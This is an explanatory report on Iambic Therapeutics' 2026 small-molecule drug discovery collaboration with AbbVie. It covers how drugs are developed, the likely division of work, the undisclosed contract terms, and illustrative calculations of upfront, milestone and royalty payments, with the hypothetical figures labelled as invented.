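# Iambic Therapeutics' drug discovery collaboration with AbbVie

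## The two companies and how a small-molecule drug is found

On 21 September 2026 the American drugmaker AbbVie and Iambic Therapeutics, a San Diego company that designs drugs with artificial intelligence, announced a multi-year collaboration to discover small-molecule drugs in immunology, neuroscience and oncology. A small-molecule drug is a compact chemical compound, usually taken as a pill, while antibodies and other large biological drugs are usually given by injection or infusion.

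### Iambic Therapeutics

Iambic launched in 2019 and raised $462 million from private investors before going public in October 2026, according to *Iambic, an AI drug discovery specialist, banks $150M in an IPO* (Wu, 2026). The company's own press material, however, gives 2020 as the founding year. Iambic's backers include the life sciences investors Nexus, Abingworth and Catalio Capital Management, the chipmaker Nvidia, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund.

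Two scientists, Tom Miller and Fred Manby, founded Iambic and still run it, Miller as chief executive and Manby as chief technology officer. Miller spent more than ten years as a professor at the California Institute of Technology, according to the Broad Institute's *Tom Miller, Co-founder and Chief Executive Officer of Iambic Therapeutics*.

Iambic combines AI models with automated laboratories. The models propose molecules, automated equipment makes them, laboratory tests measure how they behave, and the results guide the next round of proposals. Iambic (2025) reports that each round takes a week. The two main models are Enchant, which predicts the properties of drug molecules, and NeuralPLexer, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein with a drug molecule bound to it.

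The company also develops its own drugs, and all the named ones are for cancer. The most advanced, IAM1363, blocks HER2, a protein that drives the growth of some breast and lung tumours. The first patient received it in March 2024, according to The Pharma Letter, and it was still in the first phase of human trials at the time of the AbbVie deal. pharmaphorum's *Iambic files IPO after signing up AbbVie as new partner* (2026) reported that Iambic expected to apply before the end of the year for permission to test two more drugs, IAM217 and IAM-C1, in people.

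Outside cancer, Iambic has only one early programme of its own, for a neurological disease, against a target it has not named. Its experience in AbbVie's other two areas comes largely through partners. Takeda, a Japanese drugmaker, signed an agreement with Iambic in February 2026 that includes gastrointestinal and inflammatory disease, and Iambic also works with Lundbeck, a Danish company that specialises in brain diseases.

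### AbbVie

AbbVie is one of the world's largest drug companies. Its revenue was $17.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 10.3% more than a year earlier, according to SmartArena's *AbbVie v treťom štvrťroku 2026 zvýšila tržby o 10,3 %* (2026). Immunology brought in $9.2 billion of that, neuroscience $3.4 billion and oncology $1.7 billion, and the Iambic deal covers all three areas.

AbbVie is growing at 10% a year, but almost half of its revenue now comes from two immunology products, Skyrizi and Rinvoq, which will eventually lose their patents. Humira, the company's antibody for arthritis and other immune diseases, was the world's best-selling medicine for years before it lost its protection and rivals brought out near-copies. Its third-quarter sales were $683 million, down 31% from a year earlier.

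Oncology is the weakest of the three. Its sales fell by 1.5% in the second quarter, then rose by 0.8% in the third. AbbVie (2026) reported in its second-quarter results that sales of Imbruvica, a pill for blood cancers, had fallen by 29% in a year.

Small molecules are important to AbbVie, though Humira and Skyrizi are antibodies. Its small-molecule drugs include Rinvoq, the cancer drugs Imbruvica and Venclexta, the psychiatric drug Vraylar, and the migraine drugs Ubrelvy and Qulipta. These six brought in $5.6 billion in the second quarter, a third of the company's revenue.

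### From a target to an approved drug

Work on a new drug starts with a target, the protein that the drug should act on. Scientists look for evidence that changing the protein's activity would change the course of the disease. For example, they may study people who carry a mutation in the protein's gene, or switch the gene off in animals. If they choose the wrong target, they may not find out until years later, when a well-made drug reaches patients and doesn't help them.

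Chemists then need a compound to start from. In traditional screening, robots mix the target protein with hundreds of thousands of compounds, each in its own well, and instruments detect the few that alter the protein's activity. Alternatively, a computer model predicts how well each compound would fit the protein, and chemists test only the best-ranked ones. Either way, the first active compounds, or "hits", are usually weak. Chemists measure a compound's strength by the concentration that blocks half of the target's activity. A hit might need 10 micromoles per litre, while a good drug needs 10 nanomoles per litre, a thousandth as much.

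Most of the design work comes next, in lead optimisation. Besides improving the molecule's strength, chemists must make sure it does not act on similar proteins, dissolves, passes from the gut into the blood, survives the liver long enough to work, and does not harm the heart or other organs. A drug for a brain disease must also cross the barrier that keeps most chemicals out of the brain.

Improving one of these properties can worsen another. A greasier molecule often binds its target more tightly and crosses membranes more easily, but it dissolves less well and the liver tends to break it down faster. Iambic faced competing requirements with IAM1363. It wanted the molecule to block HER2, including its mutated forms, and to enter the brain, where these tumours often spread. It also wanted the molecule to spare EGFR, a protein that closely resembles HER2, because a drug that blocks both can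 cause additional side effects.

Scientists often assess a molecule's properties one by one, but Iambic says its platform optimises them together (Robinson, 2026, *AbbVie and Iambic*). A hypothetical example shows the reasoning behind this approach. If a new compound has a 50% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, about one compound in 1,000 will pass them all. Predicting one property perfectly would increase that to one in 500, while improving the chance on every test to 70% would increase it to about one in 35. Real properties are not independent, so the true gain would differ.

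Speed also matters because chemists improve a molecule in repeated rounds of designing, making and testing a batch of variants. A team that needs six weeks for each round completes about 17 in two years, while a team on Iambic's weekly schedule would complete about 100. The weekly figure comes from Iambic, and the advantage holds only if chemists learn about as much from a fast round as from a slow one.

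At the end of this work, the team names a development candidate, the one molecule it will prepare for human trials. Toxicologists give the candidate to animals, normally one rodent species and one non-rodent species, to learn which organs it harms and at what dose. Meanwhile, chemists work out how to make it in large, pure batches. The company then asks a regulator for permission to begin trials. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has 30 days to object.

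Human trials run in three phases:

- Phase 1 tests safety and dose in a few dozen people. They are usually healthy volunteers, but most cancer drugs go straight to patients.
- Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, in perhaps one or several hundred patients.
- Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in a thousand patients or more.

If the results are good enough, the company applies for approval. Cancer drugs sometimes take a shorter route. Iambic, for example, hopes to move IAM1363 from phase 1 into a registrational trial in 2027, whose results could support an application for approval.

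The times below are rough industry averages, and single programmes vary widely around them.

| Step | Typical time | Part of a partner like Iambic |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Varies; often builds on years of academic research | Sometimes advises; the large drugmaker usually chooses |
| Finding the first active compounds | About 1 year | Predicts which compounds will bind |
| Improving many properties at once | 2 to 4 years | Main contribution: designs molecules and predicts their properties |
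| Safety work before human trials | About 1 year | Usually little, once the drugmaker has its candidate |
| Phase 1 | 1 to 2 years | Usually none |
| Phase 2 | 2 to 3 years | Usually none |
| Phase 3 | 2 to 3 years | Usually none |
| Regulator's review | About 1 year | None |

Getting from a settled target to an approved drug therefore takes ten to fifteen years. At that pace, a programme that began in autumn 2026 would reach its first patient between 2030 and 2032 and the market between 2036 and 2041. As a loose comparison, Iambic's IAM1363 reached its first patient at most a little over five years after the company launched. Work on HER2 did not begin at the launch, so the programme itself may have been much faster.

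Roughly one in ten drugs that enter phase 1 trials is eventually approved, and the rate is lower for cancer drugs. Drugs are most likely to fail in phase 2, often because they don't help patients enough.

This limits what an AI design partner can do for a drugmaker. If Iambic's methods halved the time chemists spend improving a molecule, AbbVie would save one or two years out of ten to fifteen. A higher success rate in trials would be worth far more, but better chemistry can provide only part of that improvement. A better-designed molecule is less likely to fail because it causes side effects or because too little of it reaches the diseased tissue, but it will still fail if the programme targeted the wrong protein.

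### Why AbbVie buys discovery help and Iambic sells it

AbbVie has ample money and chemists. It spent about $2.3 billion, or 13.8% of its revenue, on research and development in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, it spends more in three weeks than Iambic raised privately in total before its listing.

Iambic gives AbbVie models and methods that it would otherwise have to build itself. AbbVie's executives present the deal as an addition to their own laboratories. Jonathon Sedgwick, AbbVie's head of discovery research, said that Iambic's platform could help his scientists "make more precise decisions about the molecules we pursue", and he named a better probability of success as one of the goals. The project is at an early stage, and no results from it are public yet.

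The price structure also helps, because in deals of this kind the buyer pays a modest part at the start and most of the rest only if the work succeeds. A failed programme therefore costs relatively little, which allows a large company like AbbVie to fund many at once. In June 2026 it agreed to buy Apogee Therapeutics, a developer of long-acting antibodies for immune diseases, for about $10.9 billion, its largest deal in more than half a decade according to Fidler (2026), *AbbVie to acquire Apogee, staking nearly $11B on long-acting autoimmune drugs*. In November it signed a discovery agreement worth up to $2.5 billion with Disco Pharmaceuticals, a German company that will look for cancer antibodies able to bind two targets (Gibney, 2026, *AbbVie busts a move with Disco in $2.5B dance*). Its investment arm, AbbVie Ventures, added five young biotech companies to its portfolio in 2025, in the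 same three disease areas as the Iambic deal. AbbVie's future does not depend on Iambic, which is one of several suppliers.

The collaboration appeals to Iambic first because it brings in cash. A phase 3 trial can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a company with no drug on the market has to raise that money from investors or partners. Investors have had reason to be wary of AI drug companies. Shares in Exscientia, an earlier one, had fallen about 80% from their debut price by the time it agreed to a sale in 2024 (Bell, 2026, *Iambic CEO on taking an AI drug company public*). A partner's money pays for research without Iambic having to sell new shares, and the partner normally pays for the trials of its own drugs. Other customers and investors can also see the deal as evidence that a large drugmaker's scientists looked at the technology and thought it worth paying for.

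In return, the small company gives up most of the profit if a drug succeeds. Iambic limits that loss by developing its own cancer drugs alongside its work for partners.

Agreements like this one usually combine three kinds of payment:

- An upfront payment is money that the buyer pays on signing, whatever the research later yields.
- A milestone payment is money that the buyer owes only if a programme reaches an agreed step, such as a first patient dosed or an approval.
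- A royalty is a percentage of a drug's net sales.

Iambic's agreement with Takeda has all three, along with payments for research costs and access to technology. Iambic (2026) said that the success-based payments alone could exceed $1.7 billion. The AbbVie agreement also has all three, but the companies did not announce any amounts.

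## What the agreement covers and who does the work

### The announcement

AbbVie and Iambic announced that their collaboration would cover immunology, neuroscience and oncology, but they did not name a disease or a target. The deal is limited to small molecules, so any immunology drug from it would be more like Rinvoq than Skyrizi, which is an antibody.

Miller, Iambic's chief executive, wrote on LinkedIn that the companies would apply Iambic's "molecular superintelligence platform" to programmes with "first-in-class and best-in-class potential", Robinson reported. "Molecular superintelligence" is Iambic's own term for the combination of two models, Enchant and NeuralPLexer. AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system that outperforms people at nearly everything, but these models do a much narrower job.

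A first-in-class drug is the first to treat a disease in a particular way, usually because it is the first against its target. A best-in-class drug works in the same way as existing drugs but is more effective, safer or easier to take. AbbVie's Venclexta was first-in-class because it was the first approved drug to block BCL-2, a protein that keeps some cancer cells alive. AbbVie's arthritis pill Rinvoq was not first-in-class, since it reached the market in 2019, seven years after Pfizer's related pill Xeljanz, but it now sells far more than Xeljanz.

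The first drug of its kind soon loses its advantage if a better one follows. Imbruvica was the first approved drug to block BTK, a protein that many blood cancers depend on. Later BTK drugs act on fewer other proteins. One of them, Brukinsa, controlled a common leukaemia for longer than Imbruvica in a head-to-head trial and caused fewer heart problems. This competition is one reason Imbruvica's sales have fallen.

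Iambic's models should help more with best-in-class drugs than with first-in-class ones. For a best-in-class drug, earlier drugs have shown that the target matters, so a new one has to improve on properties such as dose and side effects, which depend heavily on the design of the molecule. For a first-in-class drug, the largest doubt is often whether the target matters, and better chemistry cannot settle that. Iambic's own leading drug, IAM1363, is an attempt at a best-in-class drug because it targets HER2, and doctors have used drugs against HER2 since the 1990s. The companies did not say how many of AbbVie's programmes would be of each kind.

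The collaboration will use Enchant v3, which Iambic launched on the day of the announcement. AbbVie said the model offers "industry-leading prediction accuracy", according to pharmaphorum. Iambic will probably replace version 3 before the multi-year collaboration ends, and the companies did not say whether AbbVie would receive later versions.

### Who does what

The executives' statements are the best public evidence of how the companies will divide the work. Nicholas Donoghoe, AbbVie's chief business and strategy officer, welcomed the "purpose-built AI capabilities Iambic is bringing to our Discovery scientists" and spoke of "equipping our teams". Taken literally, this means AbbVie's own researchers will use Iambic's technology. Sedgwick, the head of discovery research, spoke of combining the platform with the "drug-hunting expertise of AbbVie scientists". His remark about the molecules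 "we pursue" suggests that those scientists will decide which ones go forward.

Miller's statement gives Iambic a larger part, because he said that the companies would apply the platform "together". None of the three said who would propose the molecules, make them or test them. Their words could describe several arrangements:

- AbbVie's chemists run Enchant on their own ideas, and AbbVie makes and tests the molecules.
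- Iambic's scientists run the models and propose molecules, which AbbVie then makes and tests.
- Iambic designs, makes and tests the molecules in its own automated laboratories and hands AbbVie a finished development candidate.

The evidence best fits an arrangement in which both companies design molecules, though this is an inference, and the division of work could differ between programmes. AbbVie has agreed to milestone payments and royalties, which are more common when a supplier helps to design particular drugs. Simple access to software is unlikely, because customers usually pay for that by the year. The executives' statements do not suggest that AbbVie will wait for finished candidates.

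Iambic was more specific about its agreement with Takeda. In February 2026 it announced that Takeda's programmes would use both Iambic's AI models and its wet labs, where scientists make and test compounds. Takeda also received access to NeuralPLexer for its wider research. Takeda pays Iambic for research costs and technology access, but AbbVie and Iambic did not mention such payments. That may mean AbbVie will do more of the laboratory work itself, though the upfront payment could also cover Iambic's costs.

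The choice of laboratory affects how much time AbbVie can save. Iambic's weekly rounds depend on its own automated equipment. Suppose a model proposes 50 molecules in a day, when chemists would have needed a week. If AbbVie's laboratories then take six weeks to make and test them, the round shrinks only from seven weeks to about six. Better choices could still help AbbVie by reducing the number of rounds needed to reach a good molecule.

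### The terms that decide the deal's worth

The companies disclosed the types of payment but no other terms of the agreement, pharmaphorum reported. The table lists the main non-financial terms in a deal of this kind.

| Term | What the companies announced | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Number and names of targets | Only the three disease areas | Limits how many drugs the deal could produce |
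| Exclusivity | Not announced | Decides whether Iambic may work on the same targets for itself or for others |
| Who makes and tests molecules | Not announced | Affects the speed of the work and Iambic's costs |
| Who owns the molecules | Not announced | Decides who may continue with a molecule if AbbVie drops it |
| Options | None announced | Would let AbbVie see results before it commits to a programme |
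| Training on AbbVie's data | Not announced | Could improve Iambic's models for its other partners too |
| Length | "Multi-year" | Limits how far Iambic can take each programme |
| Termination rights | Not announced | Decide how easily AbbVie can leave |

Iambic's prospectus may include some of these terms. The company filed it on the day of the announcement, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Iambic Therapeutics (IAM) files S-1 to bring AI drug discovery public* (2026), and filed an amended version on 8 October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Iambic Therapeutics sets $15 to $17 range* (2026). US rules require a company to attach to its prospectus any contract on which its business substantially depends. The company may black out details that it keeps confidential and that investors do not need, so an attached contract can still omit the names of targets.

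#### Targets and exclusivity

AbbVie has sometimes disclosed the number of targets in similar deals. When it announced an earlier collaboration with Tentarix Biotherapeutics, a developer of antibody-like drugs, it specified one target in oncology and one in immunology. The Iambic deal covers three disease areas, so it probably involves at least three programmes, but the companies did not confirm this.

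Exclusivity matters because Iambic also works for AbbVie's competitors. Takeda's agreement with Iambic covers cancer and inflammatory gut disease. Takeda sells Entyvio, a leading drug for Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis, and AbbVie sells Skyrizi and Rinvoq for the same conditions.

Companies in this position usually grant exclusivity one target at a time. AbbVie would propose a target, and Iambic would check whether it had already promised that target to another partner or reserved it for itself. If the target was free, Iambic would agree not to work on it for anyone else. An independent lawyer often does this check, so that neither partner learns what the other is working on. An exclusive right to a whole disease area would be worth far more to AbbVie, but Iambic's work for Takeda and on its own cancer drugs makes that very unlikely in oncology.

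#### Ownership and options

AbbVie will pay royalties on net sales, which implies that it expects to sell any drug that results. To do so, it must own the molecules or hold a licence to them. The difference matters most if AbbVie abandons a programme, because licensed rights often return to the smaller company, which can then continue alone or find another partner. If AbbVie owns the molecules, Iambic may receive nothing more from that programme.

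An option would delay AbbVie's decision. In an option deal, the smaller company carries out research up to an agreed point. The drugmaker then studies the results and either pays for the rights or walks away. AbbVie uses this structure often:

- In January 2025 it signed what AbbVie (2025) called a "collaboration and option-to-license agreement" with Neomorph. That company designs molecular glue degraders, small molecules that cause a cell to destroy a chosen protein.
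- In May 2025 it signed a similar agreement with ADARx Pharmaceuticals, covering the same three disease areas as the Iambic deal. AbbVie (2025) said that the work would focus on small interfering RNA, short strands of genetic material that stop a cell from making a chosen protein.
- The agreement with Tentarix gave AbbVie an exclusive option to acquire the programmes once Tentarix had named its candidates.

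AbbVie announced the option in all three cases. The Iambic announcement does not mention one, which suggests that AbbVie may hold rights to the molecules from the start. This would also fit the executives' emphasis on AbbVie's own scientists. The absence is not strong evidence, because companies can leave out any term they do not have to disclose.

#### AbbVie's data

AbbVie has decades of records on compounds it made and tested, including many failures that it never made public. These records are valuable for training a model because published research contains far more successes than failures. Iambic needs at least some of AbbVie's results to design molecules for AbbVie's programmes. Whether it may also use them to improve Enchant for other customers is a separate question.

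The contract could forbid Iambic from training its model on AbbVie's data, or allow it to train a private copy that only AbbVie may use. It could also let Iambic add the data to its general model. Takeda and other rivals would then benefit from AbbVie's experiments, so AbbVie would presumably want to be paid well for allowing this.

Iambic has traded for data before, giving Revolution Medicines, a cancer drug company, access to NeuralPLexer in return for access to proprietary data, according to Iambic (2025). AbbVie has already joined other drugmakers in training a shared AI model on their private records of protein structures, BioWorld reported in October 2025. The group uses federated learning, in which the model trains on each company's data inside that company's own systems and only the resulting changes to the model leave. AbbVie and Iambic could use a similar method, but neither has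 said that they will.

#### Length and termination

"Multi-year" probably refers to the period of joint research. Milestone payments and royalties normally continue after that period, for as long as a drug moves forward or sells. A programme typically takes three to five years to go from a chosen target to a development candidate, so a three-year research period would be long enough only for the fastest programmes, and a five-year period for most of those that started promptly.

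Large drugmakers usually keep the right to end such an agreement, or a single programme within it, on a few months' notice without giving a reason. If AbbVie has this right, Iambic's investors can infer little from the announced length about how long the work will last. Iambic would keep the upfront payment but lose the chance of later payments on any programme AbbVie ended, unless the contract let Iambic take the molecule elsewhere.

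### Why AbbVie made the deal

Donoghoe said that AI would be a "powerful catalyst for scientific innovation across AbbVie" and described the tools AbbVie wants as "fit-for-purpose", which suggests that its strategy is to collect specialised tools for particular jobs. AbbVie's other agreements from 2025 and 2026 support this reading, although AI is not central to all of them.

The shared model of protein structures is the closest parallel to the Iambic deal. Like NeuralPLexer, it predicts how small molecules fit into proteins. AbbVie therefore has another source of structure predictions, which may be one reason the announcement put more emphasis on Enchant. Enchant predicts a much wider range of properties, including how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug.

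AbbVie has turned to other suppliers for antibodies. Alloy Therapeutics (2026) announced an agreement in March to design an antibody discovery platform with AbbVie. Alloy uses AI and machine learning in its discovery work, but when describing the AbbVie agreement it emphasized "practical, modular tools" for scientists. The November agreement with Disco, which Gibney reported, added another antibody platform, this one for cancer.

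When AbbVie made its deal with ADARx, it had no drug on the market based on small interfering RNA, so it was buying a technology largely new to its business. It has made small-molecule drugs for decades, so with Iambic it is trying to improve something it already does well. The benefit of the Iambic deal is harder to measure, because AbbVie's chemists might have found any good molecule that emerges without Iambic's help, perhaps a year or two later. A fair test would compare many programmes that used Iambic's models with similar ones that did not, but AbbVie has not announced such a comparison.

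AbbVie also needs drugs that will arrive at different times. For the nearer future, it buys drugs that other companies have begun to test in people. Apogee's drugs include a competitor to Dupixent, a best-selling eczema treatment, as Fidler reported. At typical speeds, the programmes with Iambic would yield drugs from 2036 onwards. After settling patent disputes with several generic drugmakers in 2025, AbbVie expects no US copies of Rinvoq before April 2037. A successful immunology pill from the collaboration could therefore arrive around the time AbbVie needs to replace Rinvoq.

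## How AbbVie pays: upfront fee, milestones and royalties

AbbVie and Iambic announced that their deal includes an upfront payment, milestone payments and tiered royalties on net sales, but they did not disclose the amounts. They also did not say which steps would trigger a milestone payment or at what sales levels the royalty rate would change.

The payment figures are most likely to appear in Iambic's prospectus and later filings. When a company's business depends heavily on an agreement, the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission usually ask the company to disclose the upfront payment, the total possible milestone payments, and a royalty range no wider than about ten percentage points.

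AbbVie's accounts are less useful because they combine the upfront and milestone payments it makes to all its partners. The total can be large enough to change its profits substantially. AbbVie (2026) reported that its adjusted earnings per share more than doubled in the third quarter, to $3.82. This was partly because the same quarter of 2025 was unusually weak, with $2.7 billion of costs for experimental drugs and milestones reducing earnings per share by $1.50. A payment to Iambic of a few tens of millions of dollars would be impossible to identify in a total of that size.

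Neither company had announced a milestone payment by early December 2026, eleven weeks after the deal. A payment that soon would have been surprising, since partners in AbbVie's other discovery deals waited one and a half to two years for theirs.

### The upfront payment

AbbVie owes the upfront payment once the agreement takes effect, and contracts of this kind usually allow a few weeks to pay. Some larger deals must first pass an antitrust review. In November 2026, AbbVie agreed to pay the Japanese company Nxera Pharma $100 million upfront for a bowel disease pill, but the deal still needed antitrust clearance (Pinching, 2026, *Nxera signs $1.47bn AbbVie licensing deal*).

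AbbVie bears the risk on this part of the price, but the risk is small for a company with revenue of about $190 million a day. A hypothetical payment of $40 million would equal about five hours of AbbVie's sales and almost 9% of what Iambic raised from private investors before its listing.

Iambic also takes a risk, because its share of the work could cost more than the upfront payment. Suppose it received $30 million and spent $12 million a year on scientists, computing and laboratory tests for AbbVie. The money would run out after two and a half years, before a typical programme produced a development candidate. Iambic would have to pay for the remaining work itself unless it had earned a milestone payment by then or AbbVie covered its research costs.

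### Milestone payments

Milestones fall into three broad groups. The buyer pays research milestones for laboratory results, such as finding a promising compound or choosing a development candidate. It pays development and regulatory milestones as the drug moves through trials and approvals, often with separate payments for the United States, Europe and Japan. Sales milestones are one-off payments, in addition to royalties, that the buyer makes when a drug's annual sales first pass a set level, such as $1 billion. The companies describe the milestones as "success-based", which could cover all three groups.

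An older AbbVie deal with Nxera shows how slowly even early payments can arrive. In 2022 the two companies agreed to look for drugs against several targets in neurological disease. AbbVie paid $40 million upfront and promised up to $40 million more for near-term research milestones. Nxera Pharma (2024) announced the first $10 million in June 2024, about two years after signing. Business Weekly's *Nxera Pharma earns $10m milestone from AbbVie neurological deal* (2025) reported the second $10 million in September 2025, for finding "hit" molecules against one of the targets. Nxera Pharma (2026) reported that it earned the third payment in April 2026 and the fourth in June, both for further hits, bringing the milestone total to $40 million.

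Nxera therefore took almost four years to collect all its near-term milestones. The agreement also offers up to $1.2 billion in option, development and commercial milestones, according to BioPharma BoardRoom's *Nxera Pharma Secures Third R&D Milestone in Neurology Collaboration with AbbVie* (2026). The $40 million is only about 3% of the total milestone money Nxera could earn.

If AbbVie also agreed to pay Iambic for early hits, the first milestone payment could come in 2027 or 2028. If the first milestone requires a development candidate, the payment would probably come between late 2029 and late 2031, or sooner if Iambic's weekly rounds of design and testing shorten the work.

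Until a programme reaches a milestone, Iambic bears the risk that its work will earn nothing more. AbbVie makes each milestone payment only after seeing a result, when the programme is more likely to succeed than it was at the start. AbbVie can still lose money, because milestone payments are normally not refundable. If it paid $25 million when phase 2 began and the drug then failed, Iambic would keep the money.

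Both companies can easily establish whether a first patient has received a drug, but they might disagree about whether a compound is good enough to count as a hit. Contracts therefore define this kind of milestone with a numerical test, such as a minimum strength against the target, or leave the decision to a committee with members from both companies.

AbbVie will also control whether a programme reaches most of the later steps, because the drugmaker normally decides which trials to run. It could drop a promising molecule because its budget changed or it bought a competing drug. Contracts therefore usually require the buyer to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to develop the product. In 2024 a Delaware judge ruled that the drugmaker Alexion had broken such a promise by abandoning a drug it had obtained when it bought Syntimmune, whose former shareholders stood to receive milestone payments.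 Such lawsuits take years, however, and a company with one or two large partners may hesitate to sue one of them.

### Tiered royalties

At typical drug development speeds, Iambic would receive no royalties before 2036. Royalties in discovery deals usually range from about 5% to a little over 10% of net sales. The rates in the table are invented.

| Part of the year's net sales | Invented royalty rate | Royalty on a drug with sales of $1.5 billion |
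|---|---|---|
| First $500 million | 5% | $25 million |
| Next $500 million | 7% | $35 million |
| Everything above $1 billion | 9% | $45 million |
| Total | 7% on average | $105 million |

The tiers work like income tax bands, so each rate applies only to the sales within its band. Applying the top rate of 9% to all $1.5 billion of sales would give $135 million, almost a third too much. If sales rose to $2 billion, the extra $500 million would all fall in the top band, and Iambic would receive $150 million, or 7.5% of sales. The calculation normally starts again from the lowest band each year.

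Net sales are the money left after rebates to insurers, discounts and returns. These deductions can be large in the United States. If AbbVie listed a drug at $1,000 a month and gave back $400, the royalty would apply to the remaining $600. Government pricing can reduce net sales further. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, began paying a negotiated price for AbbVie's Imbruvica in January 2026. A lower price reduces the royalty even if the number of patients stays the same.

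Royalties usually continue in each country until the drug's main patents expire or about ten years after its launch there, whichever is later. Contracts often reduce the rate when generic copies appear. They may also let the buyer deduct from the royalties part of what it pays other companies for patents it needs to sell the drug.

Royalties spread the risk of weak sales between the two companies, because the amount AbbVie would owe Iambic rises and falls with a drug's sales. AbbVie alone pays for manufacturing and marketing, however, so Iambic would receive its percentage of sales even if AbbVie made a loss on the drug.

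### What a headline value is worth

Companies often announce a deal's headline value, the most it could pay if every programme succeeded at every step. This can be far more than a partner should expect to receive. As a hypothetical example, suppose AbbVie promised Iambic five milestone payments for a single programme, totalling $240 million.

Estimating the chance of reaching each step requires success rates for both laboratory work and human trials. Steven Paul and colleagues at the drugmaker Eli Lilly estimated the laboratory rates in *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010). Their figures imply that 51% of projects that start with a target produce a development candidate and 69% of candidates reach human trials.

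In *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), the American biotechnology trade association BIO and its partners reported that 52% of drugs in phase 1 went on to phase 2, but only 28.9% of those in phase 2 went on to phase 3. Companies then sought approval for 57.8% of the drugs in phase 3, and regulators approved 90.6% of the applications. Overall, 7.9% of the drugs that entered phase 1 reached the market.

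The chance of reaching a step is the product of all the rates before it. For the start of phase 3, it is 0.51 × 0.69 × 0.52 × 0.289, or about 5.3%.

| Step | Imaginary payment | Chance of reaching the step | Payment multiplied by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development candidate chosen | $5 million | 51% | $2.55 million |
| First patient dosed | $10 million | 35% | $3.52 million |
| Phase 2 starts | $25 million | 18% | $4.57 million |
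| Phase 3 starts | $50 million | 5.3% | $2.64 million |
| Approval | $150 million | 2.8% | $4.15 million |
| Total | $240 million | | $17.4 million |

The table shows rounded chances, but the last column is calculated from the unrounded ones. The expected total is $17.4 million, about 7% of the headline value. The approval payment makes up more than 60% of the headline value but less than a quarter of the expected total, because few programmes reach approval.

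An expected value is an average over many programmes, and a single programme would rarely pay anything close to it:

- 49% of programmes would pay nothing, because they would never produce a candidate.
- 16% would pay $5 million.
- 17% would pay $15 million.
- 13% would pay $40 million.
- 2.5% would pay $90 million.
- 2.8% would pay the full $240 million.

More programmes would make the result only slightly less uneven. With three independent programmes on these terms, the headline value would be $720 million and the expected total about $52 million. The chance of at least one approval would still be about 8%.

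The delay before each payment also reduces its value. On the typical timings given earlier, the candidate payment would come after about four years and the approval payment after twelve or thirteen. An investor who wanted a return of 10% a year would value the five payments at about $9 million today, less than 4% of the headline figure.

Royalties could add a similar amount. Suppose an approved drug sold $1.5 billion a year for ten years, which would be a great success, and paid Iambic the hypothetical royalty of $105 million a year, or $1.05 billion in total. With a 2.8% chance of approval, the expected royalties would be about $29 million, more than all the expected milestones combined. Because the money would arrive so late, the same investor would value it at only $5 million to $6 million today.

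These results depend on the disease. BIO and its partners found that 10.7% of drugs for autoimmune diseases went from phase 1 to approval, compared with 5.9% in neurology and 5.3% in oncology. With the laboratory rates unchanged, the $150 million approval payment would have an expected value of $5.6 million for an autoimmune drug, $3.1 million for a neurology drug and $2.8 million for a cancer drug. For the same headline value, the deal would be worth more to Iambic if more of the programmes were in immunology.

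Better molecules could also improve the odds. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 successes in 24 completed phase 1 trials, or 87.5%, but only 4 in 10 in phase 2. If the phase 1 rate in the example rose from 52% to 87.5% and nothing else changed, the expected total would increase from $17.4 million to about $25 million, only a tenth of the headline figure. Iambic's rate could be higher or lower, because the numbers of trials are small and the drugs came from many companies using different methods.

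### What AbbVie has paid other partners

For a rough sense of scale, the table lists five other AbbVie deals for which both the upfront payment and a maximum total are public. The maximum includes the upfront payment but not royalties.

| Partner and year | What the partner had at signing | Upfront payment | Maximum total | Upfront share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nxera, 2022 | A method for finding neurology drugs | $40 million | $1.28 billion | 3% |
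| Anima Biotech, 2023 | A method for finding drugs that act on messenger RNA | $42 million | $582 million, before sales milestones | 7% |
| IGI Therapeutics, 2025 | An antibody in human trials | $700 million | $1.93 billion | 36% |
| RemeGen, 2026 | An antibody in human trials | $650 million | $5.6 billion | 12% |
| Nxera, 2026 | A bowel disease pill | $100 million | $1.47 billion | 7% |

AbbVie paid about $40 million upfront in each of the two discovery deals, and agreed to pay between $100 million and $700 million when the partner already had a drug to license. The royalties also reflect this difference. AbbVie promised double-digit rates to IGI (Covington, 2025) and RemeGen (Goodwin, *AbbVie and Novartis Announce Billion Dollar Licensing Deals*, 2026), which had both already paid for the early work and removed some of the risk. Iambic's programmes with AbbVie are only beginning, so its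 upfront payment is more likely to resemble those in the discovery deals, though two examples are too few for a precise estimate.

The headline values of discovery deals vary more than their upfront payments. Gibney reported that Neomorph, which develops molecular glue degraders, could receive up to $1.64 billion in option fees and milestones, and that Disco could receive up to $2.5 billion. AbbVie did not announce how much it paid Neomorph upfront.

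The size of a single milestone payment is rarely public, but one is known from AbbVie's deal with EvolveImmune Therapeutics, which designs antibody-based cancer drugs. In October 2024 AbbVie agreed to pay EvolveImmune $65 million through an upfront fee and a purchase of shares, with up to $1.4 billion to follow. EvolveImmune earned $18 million in April 2026, when the work produced a named candidate. The imaginary example assumed $5 million for that step. Using $18 million instead would raise the expected total from $17.4 million to about $24 million, because a programme has a fairly good chance of producing a candidate. An early payment can therefore be worth more to a small company than a much larger one at approval.

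It is not possible to work out from these deals what AbbVie agreed to pay Iambic. A headline value is the total for all the programmes in a deal, and companies often do not say how many there are. A total of $2.5 billion could mean five programmes worth up to $500 million each or ten worth up to $250 million each. The Anima deal started with three targets, but the number in the Iambic deal is not public. Several of the totals also include option fees, and AbbVie and Iambic did not announce an option.

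The division of work also affects the price. If AbbVie's chemists make and test most of the molecules, Iambic will have lower costs and may have accepted a smaller upfront payment. AbbVie may have paid more upfront and less for each success if it has a right to use Enchant beyond the shared programmes. The three types of payment the companies announced would fit either arrangement.

Iambic was about to go public, so it may have accepted a lower price to be associated with a large partner. AbbVie may equally have paid more because Takeda had already signed an agreement with Iambic.

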